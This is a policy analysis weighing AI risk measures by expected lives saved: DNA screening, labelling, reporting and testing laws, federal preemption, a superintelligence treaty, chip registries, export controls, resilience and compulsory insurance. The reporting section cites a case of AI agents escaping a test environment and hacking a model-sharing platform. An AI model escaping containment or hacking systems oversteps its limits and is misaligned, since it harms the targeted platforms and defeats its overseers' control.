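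In 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. It did not cover private buyers, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require ways to check the location of exported chips. That would provide only part of a chip registry, which would also cover domestic chips.

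### Why labelling ranks low

A government that looked only at the size of each risk might rank labelling quite high. The 272 experts surveyed in 2025 gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If the two catastrophes were equally deadly, a policy against false information would have to remove 1.7 times as large a share of the risk it targets to do as much good as a policy against dangerous capabilities.

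Labels probably remove a much smaller share than that. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people less willing to believe and share them, but the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling them "false". It also applied to true headlines and to ones humans had written. And anyone who wants to deceive people can use a tool that adds no label.

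California's labelling law, SB 942, took effect in August 2026 and requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make. A draft federal bill would override part of it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a bill in January to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a bill against deceptive AI media in federal elections had not advanced past introduction by August.

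Labelling may still be worthwhile as a measure against fraud. It would rank higher as a policy against catastrophic risk only if false information could help someone set up a permanent tyranny and labels did much to prevent that.

### Reporting and testing

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. New York's similar law takes effect a year later, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois passed a third law that adds yearly independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers in Illinois and New York have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois shortens its deadline to 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

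These laws do little to reduce risk directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and the government gains ways to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Agreement between a free-market think tank and supporters of stronger rules suggests that such laws take less political effort than most.

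The value of incident reports depends on what a government does with them, and is zero if nobody acts on them. Suppose a later safety rule would remove 10% of a 1% chance that 100 million people will die. That rule would save 100,000 lives in expectation. If incident reports raise the chance that the government passes it in time from 20% to 30%, the reporting law would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

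A reporting law can also miss the most important incidents if it leaves out early warnings that do little damage. When OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone, or that show a much greater risk of a catastrophe.

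Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to expand the law's safeguards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the state's November recommendations, which go further. They include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state instead of by companies, and independent tests throughout training and use. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

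The last proposal, a cap on self-improving AI, would need a different place in the table. Wider reporting works whatever rivals do, but a cap would slow developers in California while others carried on. In this respect it is more like a limit on superintelligence. However, many of the leading developers are based in California, so a state cap would restrain more of the industry than most national laws could.

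Testing capacity has fewer opponents than either. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would make the federal testing centre permanent in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre would assess foreign systems as well as American ones. It can already do some of this work without a new statute, and has tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

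### Federal bills and the laws they would replace

Several federal proposals would combine reporting with other duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A September draft by Senate negotiators would go further, making AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In November, three House members published an outline for another broad bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

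The June draft and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so a ranking should credit each draft only with the risk it would remove beyond what those laws already remove. If the state laws remove 2% of a risk and a federal law would remove 3%, the federal law should be credited with one percentage point. If it would remove only 1.5%, replacing the state laws would make the country less safe.

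A federal law may also need more attention than agreement on broad principles suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds some consensus among American states and foreign governments, but notes that they still disagree about definitions and which developers to cover. Such disputes have often held up legislation.

### Places that hold and places that flip

Testing capacity and reporting duties stay near the top under most assumptions. They are fairly quick and cheap, and they keep most of their value even if rivals do nothing. They also make other policies more effective, since a government has to be able to measure something before it can enforce a limit on it. They would drop in the ranking only if the government ignored what it learned, or if a danger arrived without any measurable warning.

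DNA screening also still ranks high in most cases. It works against attackers who don't use AI, so it would still be useful if forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong. It would rank lower if AI systems learned to design dangerous sequences that reliably pass screening, or if the decisive date came before the law took effect.

The limit on superintelligence can move from the bottom of the list to the top. On the earlier assumption of a 10% chance that AI greatly helps non-experts, screening and model safeguards together save 85 to 2,125 lives a year, or 850 to 21,250 over ten years. If the two measures need five weeks of attention, they save 170 to 4,250 lives per week of attention. The table assumes that a treaty setting the limit on superintelligence would halve the risk of extinction and that governments spend 100 weeks of attention negotiating it. It shows how much those 100 weeks must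 raise the treaty's chance of adoption to do as much good per week as screening and safeguards.

| Chance of extinction without a treaty | Needed to match 170 lives a week | Needed to match 4,250 lives a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the risk that the treaty's authors consider unacceptable) | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 940 |
| 3% (median AI expert in the 2022 tournament) | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 280 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 1 in 890 | 1 in 36 |

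Someone who accepts the 10% figure should put diplomacy first even if it has only a tiny chance of success. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters might need that chance to be at least one in 36 before putting diplomacy first, which is hard to believe while the United States and China are discussing little more than incident channels. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the treaty much more than the case for screening, because most engineered epidemics would not end humanity.

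The chip registry's rank depends on the treaty's. If a treaty is impossible, the registry is mainly a tool against smuggling, but if one is likely, the registry could determine whether the treaty works, as verification did for Policy B. A government that ranked the two separately might reject the registry because there was no treaty to verify, and reject the treaty because nobody could verify it. Comparing packages of policies avoids this.

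Export controls are the hardest policy to rank because they could either reduce the risk or increase it. They may push China to negotiate, or they may make the United States less willing to. The effect could be anything from a large benefit to serious harm, so an average is a poor guide to what will happen. Knowing the two governments' intentions would help more than further forecasting, which would add little. Officials may learn about those intentions from the talks.

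Securing a model's weights is valuable for as long as equally capable models are hard to get. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that matches an American one eight months later, terrorists no longer need to steal the American model, so security has delayed their access by eight months. That could be enough time to prepare vaccines or fix software, but a ranking that counted ten years of benefit would greatly overstate the policy's value.

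An early deadline changes the ranking more than any other assumption about timing. If the decisive date is in late 2027, a treaty, a complete registry and data centres that can resist a rival state would all probably come too late. Tests under existing powers, basic security and changes to export rules could still be ready. If the date is 2038, the slower policies return to the list, and export controls look worse because China would have had over a decade to build its own chip industry.

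### How three outlooks would order the list

The three camps that the Federation of American Scientists describes disagree about more than probabilities. On AI-assisted cyberattacks, people who regard AI as overhyped would see the concern as exaggerated. Those who see AI as a normal technology would expect defences to spread over a decade or two. Those who expect superintelligence might want a revolutionary change in regulation. Applying the same reasoning to the eight policies gives roughly these orders, which are inferences and not lists that any of the camps has published:

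| Outlook | Near the top | In the middle | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is overhyped | Labelling, reporting | Testing, DNA screening | Weight security, registry, export controls, treaty |
| AI is powerful but normal | DNA screening, testing, reporting | Labelling, weight security | Registry, export controls, treaty |
| AI may become superintelligent | Treaty, registry, weight security | Testing, reporting, DNA screening | Labelling |

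The last row leaves out export controls because people with that outlook disagree about them.

Reporting and testing never rank near the bottom. The Federation of American Scientists designed its recommendations to hold across all three outlooks. But if the danger of superintelligence is real, a government that adopted only the policies every camp supports would leave out the three that would save the most lives.

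### The case for institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan named the "normal technology" outlook in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They rejected the idea of AI as a separate species that might escape human control, and argued that governments should rely on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few actors would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

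Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They think institutions provide stability in the meantime, but that many need serious reform. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, with resilience at the centre and making AI systems follow human intentions as only one part.

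Kapoor and colleagues place this view between two others. The first is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, so institutions hardly matter. They attribute it to many AI company leaders and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. The second is that existing professions and rules are fixed and the technology should be made to fit them. They accept that delay can buy useful time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

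Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to illustrate what they mean by reform. When optimists say that AI will soon cure most diseases, sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have found the right bottleneck but should also ask whether trials can be made faster without losing the protection they provide. A government could ask the same about DNA screening or incident response, where slow procedures may limit safety as much as they limit progress elsewhere.

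They do not dismiss the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want to measure it with long, open-ended tasks, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's findings on Anthropic do not contradict this, since they mostly concern well-defined tasks. But companies may be able to automate much of AI research by turning it into tasks that computers can check. If so, the gap would offer less protection than it seems to.

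They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which matters more for the ranking than the rest of their argument. If they are right, weight security and export controls only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, while vaccines, secure software and backup systems protect people after those capabilities have spread. Critical infrastructure is an obvious place to start. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. An infrastructure failure could cause serious harm even if no superintelligence or hostile state were involved.

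Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of AI safety today. It may be less short of money than it was. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But the committed money may not have been spent yet, and private funders can't rewrite a hospital's emergency plan or require a power company to keep manual controls. Those tasks still need policy attention and may well be neglected.

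Resilience is weakest against a danger that leaves nobody time to recover. Vaccines and backup systems reduce the harm from an epidemic or a cyberattack, but they would do little against an AI system that could defeat every defence at once. Kapoor and colleagues think human and organisational bottlenecks make such a sudden change unlikely. Someone who gave it even a 1% chance could accept most of their programme and still want a treaty, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

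### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Insurance could make developers pay for risks they now impose on others. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that costs $500 billion. Halving that chance would save society $2.5 billion a year in expected losses. It would save the developer only $250 million, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof".

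If the law required $200 billion of insurance, a premium that matched the risk would be about $2 billion a year. Halving the risk would then save the developer about $1 billion a year in premiums, four times its earlier incentive. An insurer could also inspect the company's safety practices, refuse to cover reckless projects and pay for safety research that would benefit all its customers.

Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread better practices, while others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists and hide information.

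Trout thinks frontier AI is a promising case for mandatory insurance, because developers are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each has too little reason to fund safety research that its competitors could use. A broad mandate would probably attract insurers who competed on price and covered routine claims, so Trout proposes one limited to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers. Ideally, those developers would own it as a mutual, so that each would lose money if another was careless. The law would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because these leave the risk with that company.

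Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in such a mandate but did not fund the research. Trout accepts that insurers will have trouble pricing a risk with so little history, and points to nuclear power and terrorism as other risks they have had to try to price.

Private cover for an American nuclear accident is limited to about $16 billion. Each plant must carry about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a shared pool that brings the total up to that limit. Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond it. American property insurers together have roughly $1.1 trillion of capital to pay unexpected claims. At the government's value of a statistical life, that would cover about 77,000 deaths. The loss of everyone in the United States would be valued at $4.7 quadrillion, more than 4,000 times the insurers' capital.

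Any limit on cover also makes the insurer treat all losses above it alike. An insurer with a $200 billion limit pays the same for a $300 billion disaster as for one that kills a billion people, so it has no financial reason to prefer safeguards against the second. It might even accept a slightly higher chance of extinction in return for fewer ordinary accidents. Compulsory insurance therefore has the same flaw as the top band of the British risk matrix.

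The mandate could still be useful within those limits. Many failures that would cost tens or hundreds of billions, such as the collapse of a payment system, share causes with larger ones, and an insurer that demanded better control of AI agents would make both less likely. The mandate would take a major law and perhaps years to set up, so it belongs with the slower policies in the table. Developers would also have to pay premiums that their Chinese competitors would not.

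Larger risks need rules that take effect before any damage, such as Tan's deposit for uncertified deployments or the shutdown power that California is considering. A government could also charge developers a fee for the uninsurable part of the risk and spend the money on prevention. If the lives of everyone in the United States are valued at $4.7 quadrillion, a developer would pay $4.7 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Developers would dispute the estimates of their own risk, and the official who made those estimates would need the testing capacity that ranks near the top of the list.
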